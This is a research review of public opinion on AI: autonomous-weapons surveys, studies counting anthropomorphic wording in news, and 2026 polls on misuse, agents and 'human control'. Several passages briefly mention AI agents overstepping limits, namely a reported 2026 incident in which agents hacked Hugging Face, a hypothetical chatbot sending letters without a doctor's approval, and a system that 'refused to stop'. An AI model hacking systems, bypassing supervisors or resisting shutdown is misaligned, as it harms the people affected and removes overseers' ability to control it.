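Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target influenced people similarly in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

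*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), however, found in three experiments with a representative American sample that a system's degree of autonomy had little effect on trust in its reliability. Perhaps people rate an autonomous drone as less reliable mainly when they have to compare it directly with a piloted one. The same experiments found that people blamed the operator less for civilian deaths as the machine's autonomy increased, much as participants blamed Henry Brown less when the AI chose to rob the bank by itself.

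None of these experiments varied the weapons' destructive power. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a similar study of other weapons, in which 1,046 Americans judged strikes that differed in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected deaths mattered most, but even when those were equal, people preferred cyberattacks most and nuclear weapons least. People may likewise dislike "killer robots" as a category, before they learn what a particular weapon does. Repeating the drone experiment with a larger warhead in some scenarios could test whether destructive power adds to the dislike.

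### Nine countries in 2026

The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | AI supports a decision | A human stays in the loop | AI acts by itself |
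|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying potential targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

The last use was the least popular in every country. Removing the human also reduced support more when the AI was killing than when it was jamming radios. People were more willing to accept an AI system that picks targets for an air strike, which is a demanding and deadly job, than one that fires by itself. They seem to distinguish capability from autonomy fairly well when a question describes both. However, the comparison is slightly imperfect because the six uses also differ in other ways. For example, suggesting an attack is a milder act than destroying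 a unit, regardless of whether a human or an AI makes the decision.

The fully autonomous weapon still averaged above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except the United Kingdom, where it averaged 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4.) Americans in January 2026 rated such a weapon as slightly more appropriate than not, although 74% of the Maryland respondents had wanted a treaty against it five months earlier. The most likely reason is that the surveys described the weapons differently. Jungherr and colleagues described a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, with no civilians in sight, while the Maryland briefing included a warning that the weapons might fire on civilians.

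People who agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less favourable to the fully autonomous weapon (a standardised coefficient of −0.17, where 0 means no relationship). This belief had almost no relationship with support for the six uses taken together (−0.02). People who hold it object specifically to machines that decide to kill, rather than to military uses of AI in general. This is consistent with the Corion experiments, where reading about a self-directed assistant had no reliable effect on support for general AI bans.

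Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI, including loss of control and threats to humanity, were slightly more favourable to military AI (0.13) and to the fully autonomous weapon (0.19). Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may fear AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it. Another possibility is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. The model also controls for principled opposition, so it leaves out any effect that fear has by increasing that opposition. Even so, these data don't support the idea that the people most afraid of AI are the ones demanding limits on autonomous weapons.

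### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department argued publicly over autonomous weapons. According to Jungherr and colleagues, the dispute was over restrictions the company wanted to place on military uses of its systems. Whether a language model becomes part of an autonomous weapon after Anthropic delivers it depends on what the military connects it to and who selects the targets, so a company concerned about autonomy has to restrict how its customer uses the product. The six questions in the nine-country survey did not mention the dispute, so the answers can't show which side the public took.

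Rocco, in *New Poll*, reports that 75% of Americans polled by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. This position is much weaker than the one the Maryland respondents endorsed, a ban on weapons that fire without a human decision. A Pentagon official could agree with the advocacy group's statement, point out that Directive 3000.09 already requires appropriate human judgment, and still approve a weapon that the Maryland treaty would forbid.

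## How news reports describe AI

Newspaper readers, unlike participants in the Corion and drone experiments, usually have to infer who is in control from the reporter's wording. If reporters often describe AI as thinking, wanting and deciding, readers could overestimate its autonomy even when every fact in the article is correct. Several research groups have counted such wording in the news, and their conclusions look contradictory.

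### Nearly every article, or hardly any?

*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, with anthropomorphic descriptions of AI in 88% of the 49 news articles sampled. BBC News, the New York Times and The Register published the articles in May and June 2023, with AI, ChatGPT or a similar term in the title. Students picked out the sentences that made a claim and sorted them into three levels of anthropomorphism, and an academic reviewed every label. "We trained the model on the dataset" is not anthropomorphic. "The model learnt" is ambiguous, because a specialist reads it as a metaphor but a novice may take it literally. "The model understands" is explicitly anthropomorphic.

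In a 2025 study, four American language scholars, Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith, searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for mental verbs, such as "learns", "understands" and "needs", paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT" (Draisey, 2026, *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*). Such pairs were uncommon, and some did not treat the technology as a person. Aune called the result "the exact opposite of what I was expecting".

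For *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI from 15 outlets. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Among those 1,631 articles, 742 described the model as performing an action, and 144 also used wording that attributed a mind to it.

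| Study | Texts | Period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shardlow and colleagues | 49 articles, three outlets | May–June 2023 | At least one claim in human terms, including "learnt" | 88% of articles |
| Shardlow and colleagues | 756 claims in the same articles | May–June 2023 | A claim in human terms | 24.5% of claims |
| Aune and colleagues | Over 20 billion words, 20 countries | Early AI coverage to recent | A mental verb paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT" | Uncommon |
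| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 1,631 articles on LLMs | 2022–2024 | The model as the doer of an action | 45.5% of articles |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | The same articles | 2022–2024 | Wording that implies a mind | 8.8% of articles |
| Nguyen and Wischnewski | All 18,032 articles on AI | 2022–2024 | LLMs described as having a mind | 0.8% of articles |

Most of the disagreement comes from the unit the researchers counted. The articles in Shardlow and colleagues' sample contained about 15 claims each. If 24.5% of claims were anthropomorphic and these were scattered at random, the chance that an article with 15 claims contained at least one would be 1 − 0.755¹⁵, or about 99%. The actual figure of 88% is lower because such claims cluster in some articles. We should therefore expect a very high share of articles to contain an anthropomorphic claim, even though about three in four claims are not anthropomorphic.

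Length also explains much of the gap between journalists and scientists. The share of research abstracts with anthropomorphic wording is given as 74% in the paper's summary, but the paper's own counts are 386 out of 603, or 64%. Both figures are well below 88%. However, an abstract has only about six claims, and the share of individual claims with anthropomorphic wording is almost the same in abstracts (22.7%) and news (24.5%). Journalists do use the stronger wording, explicit anthropomorphism, more often, in 7.3% of news claims compared with 2.9% of claims in abstracts, although the news figure is based on only 55 sentences.

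Definitions affect the results nearly as much as the unit does. Without the ambiguous claims, such as those with "learnt", the share of news articles counted falls from 88% to 47%. The Iowa State search was narrower in that it paired verbs only with "AI" or "ChatGPT", so it missed sentences like "the chatbot knows" or "Gemini thinks". It also picked up irrelevant sentences, so the researchers read the matches in context. For example, "AI means fewer jobs for translators" contains a verb from their list but does not describe a machine's intentions. Mackiewicz told Draisey that fixed lists of forbidden words are a mistake because anthropomorphism "exists on a spectrum".

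The choice of outlets probably made a smaller difference. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that the New York Times, the Straits Times and the news agency AFP used wording that implied a mind more often than other outlets did, while regions did not differ reliably (p = .75). Since the New York Times was one of only three outlets in the 88% study, that figure may be somewhat high for the press in general. But outlets that use such wording more often than average can still use it rarely. *Exploring AI identity (2025)*, a study of news sites in Singapore, where the Straits Times is published, found that they portray conversational AI as a tool rather than a social actor.

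### One article under several rules

The following article is invented. Each sentence counts as one claim.

**Hospital trials ChatGPT for discharge letters**

1. The hospital has used ChatGPT to draft 4,000 letters since March.
2. A doctor checks and signs each letter.
3. The software learned the hospital's style from old letters.
4. ChatGPT understands most of the abbreviations in doctors' notes.
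5. The trial has cost £60,000.
6. Each ward saves about an hour a day.
7. Two patients received letters with the wrong dose.
8. Pharmacists now check every dose.
9. A union wants an outside body to review the trial.
10. The hospital will publish its results in the autumn.

Sentence 3 is ambiguous under Shardlow and colleagues' scheme, and sentence 4 is explicit. They score each claim 0 for plain wording, 0.5 for ambiguous or 1 for explicit, then average the scores across the article. This article scores (0.5 + 1)/10 = 0.15.

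| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the article contain any claim in human terms? | Yes |
| What share of its claims are in human terms? | 20% |
| What share are explicitly so? | 10% |
| What is its average score, from 0 to 1? | 0.15 |
| How many mentions of ChatGPT go with a mental verb? | 1 of 3, including the headline |
| Is a language model the doer of an action anywhere? | Yes |
| Is AI the doer in the headline? | No |

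An article can be truthfully described as anthropomorphising AI even if 80% of its sentences don't. Counting articles makes sense if a single vivid phrase is enough to shape what a reader believes, but the share of sentences is a better guide if the effect builds up through repetition. Nobody has settled which is true, so neither the 88% figure nor the finding that such wording is rare measures how much it influences readers.

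### AnthroScore: hide the name and guess the pronoun

*ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of anthropomorphism that doesn't need a list of anthropomorphic words. It relies on the English convention of using "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things.

1. Take every sentence that mentions the AI system, and hide the system's name.
2. Have a language model that was trained to fill gaps in text estimate how likely each possible word is to fill this one.
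3. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", and separately those of the non-human pronouns, such as "it". The sentence's score is A = ln(P human / P non-human), where ln is the natural logarithm.
4. Average the scores of all the sentences.

A score of 0 means the surrounding words suit a person and a thing equally well. A score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a nonhuman one, and a score of −1 means the reverse. Three sentences in the invented article mention the software, and the probabilities below are also invented.

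| Sentence with the name hidden | P human | P non-human | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital has used ___ to draft 4,000 letters | 0.01 | 0.40 | −3.69 |
| ___ learned the hospital's style from old letters | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| ___ understands most of the abbreviations | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.79 |

The average is −0.63, so the article's wording fits a thing about 1.9 times as well as it fits a person. The sentence about using ChatGPT outweighs the one about understanding.

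To check the measure, two researchers labelled 400 real sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. Ordinary technical writing evidently treats software as non-human. In the randomly drawn part of the sample, the average score was −3.28, which means the context favoured a non-human pronoun by about 27 to 1.

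Cheng and colleagues then compared about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers with 13,719 headlines and opening lines from news articles that cited such papers. The news text scored higher in all ten of the largest research fields. Scores for abstracts rose over fifteen years, but the researchers found no significant rise for news. Because every news article cited a research paper, the result applies more to science reporting than to coverage of product launches or accidents.

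AnthroScore also has a drawback as a guide to what readers are told. It measures how an AI's name is used grammatically, so a reader could draw the opposite conclusion from the one a sentence's score suggests. One of the paper's high-scoring examples begins "Large language models don't actually think", and it scores high because "models" is the subject of "think". A low-scoring example credits the company DeepMind with pioneering AI models that can mimic human cognition, and it scores low because the models are something that DeepMind makes. Another high-scoring example concerns attacks that "fool" image-checking algorithms, which presents the software as a victim.

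Shardlow and colleagues compared AnthroScore with their students' labels for research abstracts and found a correlation of only 0.19. They concluded that AnthroScore was unsuitable for detecting what the students had marked. That seems fair, but the low correlation doesn't show which is wrong, because the students judged whether a phrase was human-like, while AnthroScore reflects whether a pronoun would fit.

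### Headlines before and after ChatGPT

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) examines 1,682 headlines about AI from the six months before and the six months after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The headlines came from one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany. Their number rose from 273 before the launch to 1,409 after it.

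Sanguinetti and Palomo created an index to measure "AI anxiety", which they define as an unsettling impression that AI is alien, opaque and independent of humans. The index combines nine features of a headline. These include whether AI performs the action, whether its verb is normally used for people, whether the headline mentions a danger, and whether it uses questions, pronouns or the future tense. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 10.59% overall, but it rose by 61.41% in regional papers and fell by 6.82% in national ones.

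These percentages are a more reliable guide to the direction of each change than to its size. The researchers rescaled the index to run from 0 to 10, so its zero point is arbitrary, and a percentage change depends on where zero lies. A rise from 2 to 3 is a 50% increase, but if every score were five points higher, the same rise would be from 7 to 8, or 14%.

Part of the rise in the regional papers' average anxiety score also comes from a change in which papers were writing about AI. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper, had the lowest score of all ten newspapers. Before ChatGPT, it published 79 AI headlines, more than three-quarters of the roughly 100 that the study's growth rates imply for the five regional papers together. Its share then fell to about a third because papers that had published little about AI began covering it more. The Münchner Merkur published nearly 38 times as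 many AI headlines as before. Adding more headlines from papers with higher anxiety scores would raise the regional average even if no paper changed its style. La Voz de Galicia's own score also rose by 59%, so the mix of papers doesn't explain the whole increase.

A high score does not necessarily mean that a newspaper's wording exaggerates autonomy. Manchester Evening News had the highest score of the ten but seldom made AI the doer in its headlines. Ouest France and the Münchner Merkur often did, and they ranked lower.

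The index's danger feature is the most awkward one for studying conflation, because it does not separate misuse from misalignment. Sanguinetti and Palomo had a language model check each headline for four kinds of threat, including that AI could "escape human control" and that people could use it to "discriminate, kill, disinform, steal". A headline with any of the four counted as negative. A story about fraudsters using a chatbot therefore raises the index by the same amount as a story about a machine that resists shutdown.

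Coverage can also become more worried while still treating AI as a tool. *Exploring AI identity*, a study of Singapore's news sites, found more emphasis on risks, regulation, responsibility and conflict after ChatGPT's release. A reader of those sites might well have wanted more rules by 2023 without being told that chatbots had a will of their own.

### "Understands" and "decided"

All of these studies count human-like wording, but such wording can express two different claims. "ChatGPT understands doctors' abbreviations" is a claim about capability. It doesn't suggest that ChatGPT does anything until someone gives it a note to read, though it may be exaggerated and Bender and Inie would object to the verb. "ChatGPT decided to send the letters without a doctor's signature" is a claim about autonomy, and it would be alarming even if ChatGPT were bad at writing letters.

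If the second sentence replaced sentence 4 in the invented article, the article would still contain one explicit claim in ten, its average score would still be 0.15, and ChatGPT would still be the doer of an action. But the article would now describe a system that had bypassed its supervisors instead of a useful drafting tool.

Human-like wording and autonomy can also come apart completely, as these invented sentences show.

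| Sentence | What it claims | Human-like wording? |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot understands Portuguese." | Capability | Yes |
| "The chatbot decided to contact the customers." | Autonomy | Yes |
| "The program scored 95% on the surgeons' exam." | Capability | Hardly any |
| "The program sent emails for three weeks with nobody approving them." | Autonomy | Hardly any |

The last sentence is the most useful of the four to someone thinking about regulation, because readers learn more about autonomy from it than from the word "decided". A search for mental verbs would miss it. If reporters followed the common advice to avoid anthropomorphism, they would remove some misleading hints about autonomy, but they would still have to state plainly what a person had approved.

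Sanguinetti and Palomo draw on earlier work by Johnson and Verdicchio, who blame part of AI anxiety on a confusion between two senses of "autonomy": the freedom and moral choice that people have, and the engineering sense, which applies to machines that can do things like respond to their surroundings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks and remedies, likewise separates operational agency from stronger kinds that involve intention or responsibility. It adds that active verbs can suggest an agent acting on purpose.

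Glessmer (2026) summarises a classification by Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and a colleague that separates claims about capability from claims about autonomy. It has one category for words about thinking and another for words that make the machine an agent. For thinking words, it suggests terms for what the software does, so that "speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription". For agent words, it suggests making people the subject of the sentence, so that "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". Bender and Inie consider words about cognition the most prominent type of anthropomorphism. If that is also true of the news, most of the wording in these counts exaggerates what AI can do but gives little indication of whether it acts alone.

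Other researchers use definitions that combine capability with autonomy. De Haan's (2025) thesis on 23,000 news articles and 3.4 million tweets defines agentic framing as language that attributes human-like "autonomy, cognition, or emotion" to AI. Because this definition counts all three together, the total cannot show whether journalists encourage people to fear self-directed machines.

Nguyen and Wischnewski come closest to a usable separation of capability from autonomy, because they coded whether an article made the model the doer separately from whether it implied that the model had a mind. Of the 742 articles that made a language model the doer, only 144 also implied that it had a mind, and none described it as having feelings. But "doer" is still too broad a category, because it includes both "ChatGPT writes essays" and "ChatGPT refused to stop", and only the second suggests that anyone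 has lost control.

They also found that articles sometimes use human-like wording to criticise AI. Some called chatbots "bullshitters", for example, which treats them as people but means that their answers are unreliable. Only about 6% of the sentences in which a language model was the subject openly denied that the software is an agent.

A direct test of whether news reports confuse capability with autonomy would start with articles about an impressive AI result, such as a high exam score. Coders would check whether the reporter also said or implied that the system acts by itself, and whether the facts supported this. The 2,188 sentences that Nguyen and Wischnewski coded by hand would be a good starting sample. Checking the facts is essential because a verb such as "decided" can be accurate. Most of the articles in these collections date from 2022 to 2024, and more than four-fifths of Nguyen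 and Wischnewski's articles on language models mentioned ChatGPT, which at that time mostly responded to prompts. But a reporter who writes in 2026 that a coding agent decided to delete a file may be using the most accurate verb available.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

Counting words doesn't show how readers interpret them, and experiments on that question have produced mixed results. In a dissertation, Petersen found that agentive wording led readers to treat AIs more as agents than as objects, and helped them process sentences that pair an AI with a verb normally reserved for living things. Petersen concludes that such wording has a high risk of causing unconscious anthropomorphism, especially in people who already tend to think of AI as human-like. These effects on how people read a sentence don't necessarily change their considered opinions.

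The experiment by Hou and colleagues is more relevant to opinions. It found little effect of wording on blame or on fear of losing control. It also measured views on whether AI would replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. With results for the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

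The results for language models alone are less reassuring. The evidence favoured no effect on seven of the thirteen outcomes, including the effectiveness of safety testing, but was inconclusive on others, including fear of losing control. Only the outcome about whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years showed any sign of an effect. That is a belief about capability, which fits the idea that words like "think" mainly inflate what readers expect AI can do. But the evidence was weak, and one such result among thirteen could easily be chance.

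The experiment also could not separate the two kinds of claim, because its human-like phrases, such as "think and make the decisions they do", could contain both a thinking word and a deciding word. A reporter's verbs may also matter more in accounts of real incidents, such as press coverage of the 2026 Hugging Face incident, where readers learn from "decided" who started the event.

To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. They measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, where a factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. After reading the warnings, people had a more negative view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37).

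The finding on society is solid because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The finding on safety testing is weaker because they answered different questions before and after, and everyone received them in the same order. Some of the drop might have occurred because the later questions led people to give gloomier answers. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between anthropomorphic and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions at each stage.

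Even for the warnings, the evidence of an effect on fear of losing control was inconclusive. The researchers also report strong evidence that the warnings made people describe a chatbot in more human terms in a short writing task. But the Bayes factor they give is only 2.7, and they call a factor of 2.9 "weak" in the next paragraph, so either the number or the description is a mistake.

If the drop in confidence about safety testing is real, readers might see less point in capability rules that require tests, or they might want the government to ban powerful systems altogether. Hou and colleagues did not ask participants which rules they wanted.

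## The 2026 polls on misuse, AI agents and human control

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked Americans which of two sources of AI harm concerned them more, a question pollsters often leave out when they ask whether people fear AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% about "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

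The university polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Misuse led by 19 points, which exceeds the margin of about 6 points for the gap between two answers to the same question. It led even though the poll followed warnings about "rogue AI agents" and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

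In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 52% worried more about people using AI than about agents, and the two figures add up to 125%, at least a quarter of adults must have held both views, perhaps because they pictured a terrorist with a very capable tool. The 73% therefore can't be reported simply as fear of machines that turn on their makers.

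The answers "people" and "agents" can overlap. If a fraudster orders an agent to empty bank accounts and leaves it to work out how, the crime fits both. The question also measures only which worry is greater, so the 33% are the people who fear agents more than misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so many people outside the 33% fear agents too.

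### Do the two groups want different rules?

If people's policy demands follow the danger they have in mind, those who worry about misuse should want rules on how people use AI, and those who worry about agents should want limits on AI autonomy. Quinnipiac's announcement reports support for each policy in the whole sample, but not within each of these groups. The main policy questions also didn't ask respondents to choose between kinds of rule.

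- 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.
- 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.
- Out of four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The other two options and "no opinion" account for the remaining 23%.

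The totals still limit how far the groups can differ. Only 14% of adults did not support independent safety standards. Even if all of them were among the 33% who were more worried about agents, the rest of that group, 19% of adults, would have supported the standards. Support within the group was therefore at least 58%. The table gives the same calculation for the other answers.

| Position | All adults | Lowest possible share of those more worried about misuse | Lowest possible share of those more worried about agents |
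|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails are important | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Require independent safety standards | 86% | 73% | 58% |
| Slow or stop development | 77% | 56% | 30% |
| Stop development | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Most people in both groups therefore wanted independent standards, which could cover misuse, autonomy or both. Most of those who worried mainly about misuse also wanted to slow or stop development. They have a good reason to want this, because slowing development limits how powerful the next tools will be, even though fraudsters can already do plenty of harm with existing models.

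The last row matters most for conflation, but the totals provide no useful information about it. People who fear agents could make up most of those who wanted to stop, or hardly any of them. Quinnipiac could settle this by cross-tabulating the pace question with the question about people and agents.

### What "human control" could mean

A week after the Quinnipiac results, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly.

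"Human control" could refer to at least three arrangements, although it sounds like a demand for limits on autonomy. To tell them apart, suppose an airline uses an AI agent to pay refunds.

| Meaning of "human control" | What the airline would need | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | A clerk who approves every refund before the agent pays it | Autonomy rule |
| A means of shutdown | A manager who can halt the agent at once, though it normally pays refunds unwatched | Autonomy rule |
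| Control over the companies | Regulators or courts that can make the airline and the agent's developer answer for what it does | Could be any of the three |

The airline could satisfy any one of these without the others. For example, a clerk might approve every payment while the government had no power over the airline. An off-switch would reassure someone who fears an agent that resists its owners, but not a passenger who distrusts the owners themselves.

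The Associated Press story on the poll, carried by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), quotes two people whose concerns show how much the meanings can differ. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentions the film "Terminator", in which robots kill people, but his main concern is losing work to self-driving trucks, which would be doing exactly what their owners wanted. He uses the word "control" to describe his own powerlessness: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, complains that the government will "allow these companies to do whatever they want", which better off-switches would not prevent.

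Other polls suggest the third meaning is common. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Someone with so little trust in companies might reasonably support "human control" and mean control by people other than those now in charge.

Evidence supports the first meaning too. In the March edition of the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 81% wanted both AI and a human to read medical scans, even if AI proved more accurate. A scan-reading program has almost no autonomy, so these people wanted a person to check a tool's work.

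If the eight in ten divided evenly among the three arrangements, and each person wanted only one, about 27% would support each. That is the most pessimistic reading, and many people probably want all three. But a legislator who cites the AP-NORC result in support of an off-switch requirement is guessing at what respondents meant. A follow-up question asking which of the three arrangements mattered most would remove much of the guesswork.

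### Using AI without letting it decide

Rutgers University's survey is more specific about control because it covers particular decisions and how much of each one AI should make. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports answers from 5,154 adults surveyed between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment.

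Many more would let AI assist with these decisions but not make the final call (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). These people distinguish between using a capable system and letting it act alone. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the survey report, concludes that people "draw the line at letting AI make unsupervised decisions" that seriously affect lives.

That describes only part of the sample. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said that AI shouldn't play any role. They object to using AI even as a tool. A ban on AI in parole decisions would be a use rule, and would apply even to a program that only summarises a prisoner's file for a judge. This objection may have little to do with autonomy. People might think that such programs are biased, or that a prisoner deserves a human's attention.

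Even people who reject unsupervised decisions may not have in mind a machine with a will of its own. An employer could give a very simple program the final say over job applicants, as with the bank's loan formula.

The survey is evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation for the worry. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72%, yet half described themselves as worried, as did 48% of daily users. Given a choice, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Respondents were online survey volunteers rather than a random sample, though the researchers used quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the population.

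Respondents judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and on average got 48% right, no better than guessing. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but they averaged only 49%. The quiz shows considerable confusion about AI in general, but it did not test whether people confuse capability with autonomy. Their answers about hiring and parole suggest that many can tell the two apart when a question spells out the difference.

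### What people counted as AI in 2019

People may also differ over what "AI" includes. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe studied this in an experiment with 2,000 Americans, published in 2019 through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They randomly assigned each participant one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten applications used it.

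The choice of term changed people's answers for nine of the ten applications, including Google Search, film recommendations and factory robots. The exception was social robots that interact with humans (p = .369). The next smallest effects were for driverless vehicles and for drones that need no human controller. People apparently thought all four terms applied about equally well to machines that move around by themselves, but saw more difference between the terms when describing a search engine. If that is still true, the word "AI" in a survey question may fairly easily make people think of self-operating machines. But ChatGPT did not exist in 2019, and most people who hear "AI" now have probably used a chatbot.

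Zhang and Dafoe also found signs that even then, people were more concerned about misuse. Participants estimated how likely thirteen problems were to affect large numbers of Americans. Their average estimates were 69% for surveillance and digital manipulation, 67% for data privacy and 66% for cyber attacks, compared with 60% for the problem of aligning AI with human values and 55% for failures of critical AI systems. Participants did not have to choose between the problems, and some, such as data privacy, could involve carelessness as well as misuse. But the order resembles Quinnipiac's 2026 result.

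One comparison comes closer to measuring attitudes to capability. Support for developing "high-level machine intelligence", roughly meaning machines that outperform people at almost all paid work, was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI. People were therefore slightly less keen on the more capable technology, but a machine described as better than people at their jobs threatens those jobs whether or not it acts alone.

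### Why nearly every rule wins a majority

Zhang and Dafoe also asked their 2,000 participants whether AI, robots, or both should be "carefully managed", choosing the wording at random for each person. The wording made no detectable difference (p = .146). In the United States, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. In an earlier European Union survey that asked about AI and robots, 88% agreed. Few people would oppose managing a technology carefully, so the word "robots" had little room to raise support.

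Many later questions have the same problem. In the Rutgers survey, about three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates or makes decisions about people, and fewer than 6% disagreed. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% favoured banning sentient AI and 63% favoured banning smarter-than-human AI, although the first ban concerns feelings and the second concerns capability.

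*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 answers, distinguishing soft regulation, such as slowing development, from strong regulation, meaning bans. Support for both was higher among people who trusted the government more and lower among those who trusted AI companies more. Perceived risk also predicted support. Support for a ban may therefore reflect distrust of the industry as much as a view about what the ban would cover. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* suggests four sources of public concern. One is science fiction and the mass media, and another is the behaviour of existing AI systems.

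Statements win majorities partly because people without a firm opinion tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 people in 100 want AI developers to need a licence, 30 do not, and 30 have never thought about it. If 24 of the last 30 agree out of politeness or haste, a pollster will find 64% support for licensing. But if the same 24 also agreed with the opposite statement, that developers should be free to work without a licence, it would win a majority too, with 30 + 24 = 54%. If the pollster offered the two positions side by side and the undecided people split evenly, licensing would win by 55% to 45%.

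People can also sincerely agree with statements that seem to conflict. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans expected using AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so advocates on either side could quote a majority. In the same survey, 45.4% agreed that AI would make the average person's life better and 34.9% that it would make it worse.

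The same goes for policies. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, nearly three-quarters of Americans favoured slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause. More than a third must have supported both. AP-NORC likewise asked people to rate the government's priorities one at a time, without asking what should happen when those priorities conflict. About eight in ten rated protecting workers as highly important, and about as many said the same of human control. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important.

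Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this kind of research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they sample and when. A majority for an autonomy rule is therefore weak evidence that people want that rule in particular. It is equally weak evidence that they confuse capability with autonomy, since they would probably have agreed to a capability rule if asked about one.

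### What forced choices and stated costs change

When Quinnipiac offered four paces of AI development, only 30% chose to stop, less than half the share who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. The questions differ, since the 2023 question concerned a permanent-sounding ban on a future technology and Quinnipiac's option was a halt until somebody can evaluate safety. But Americans had not become calmer in between (Rutgers found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% after late 2024), so much of the difference is probably because Quinnipiac offered milder options to people who would have agreed to a ban if asked only about that. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

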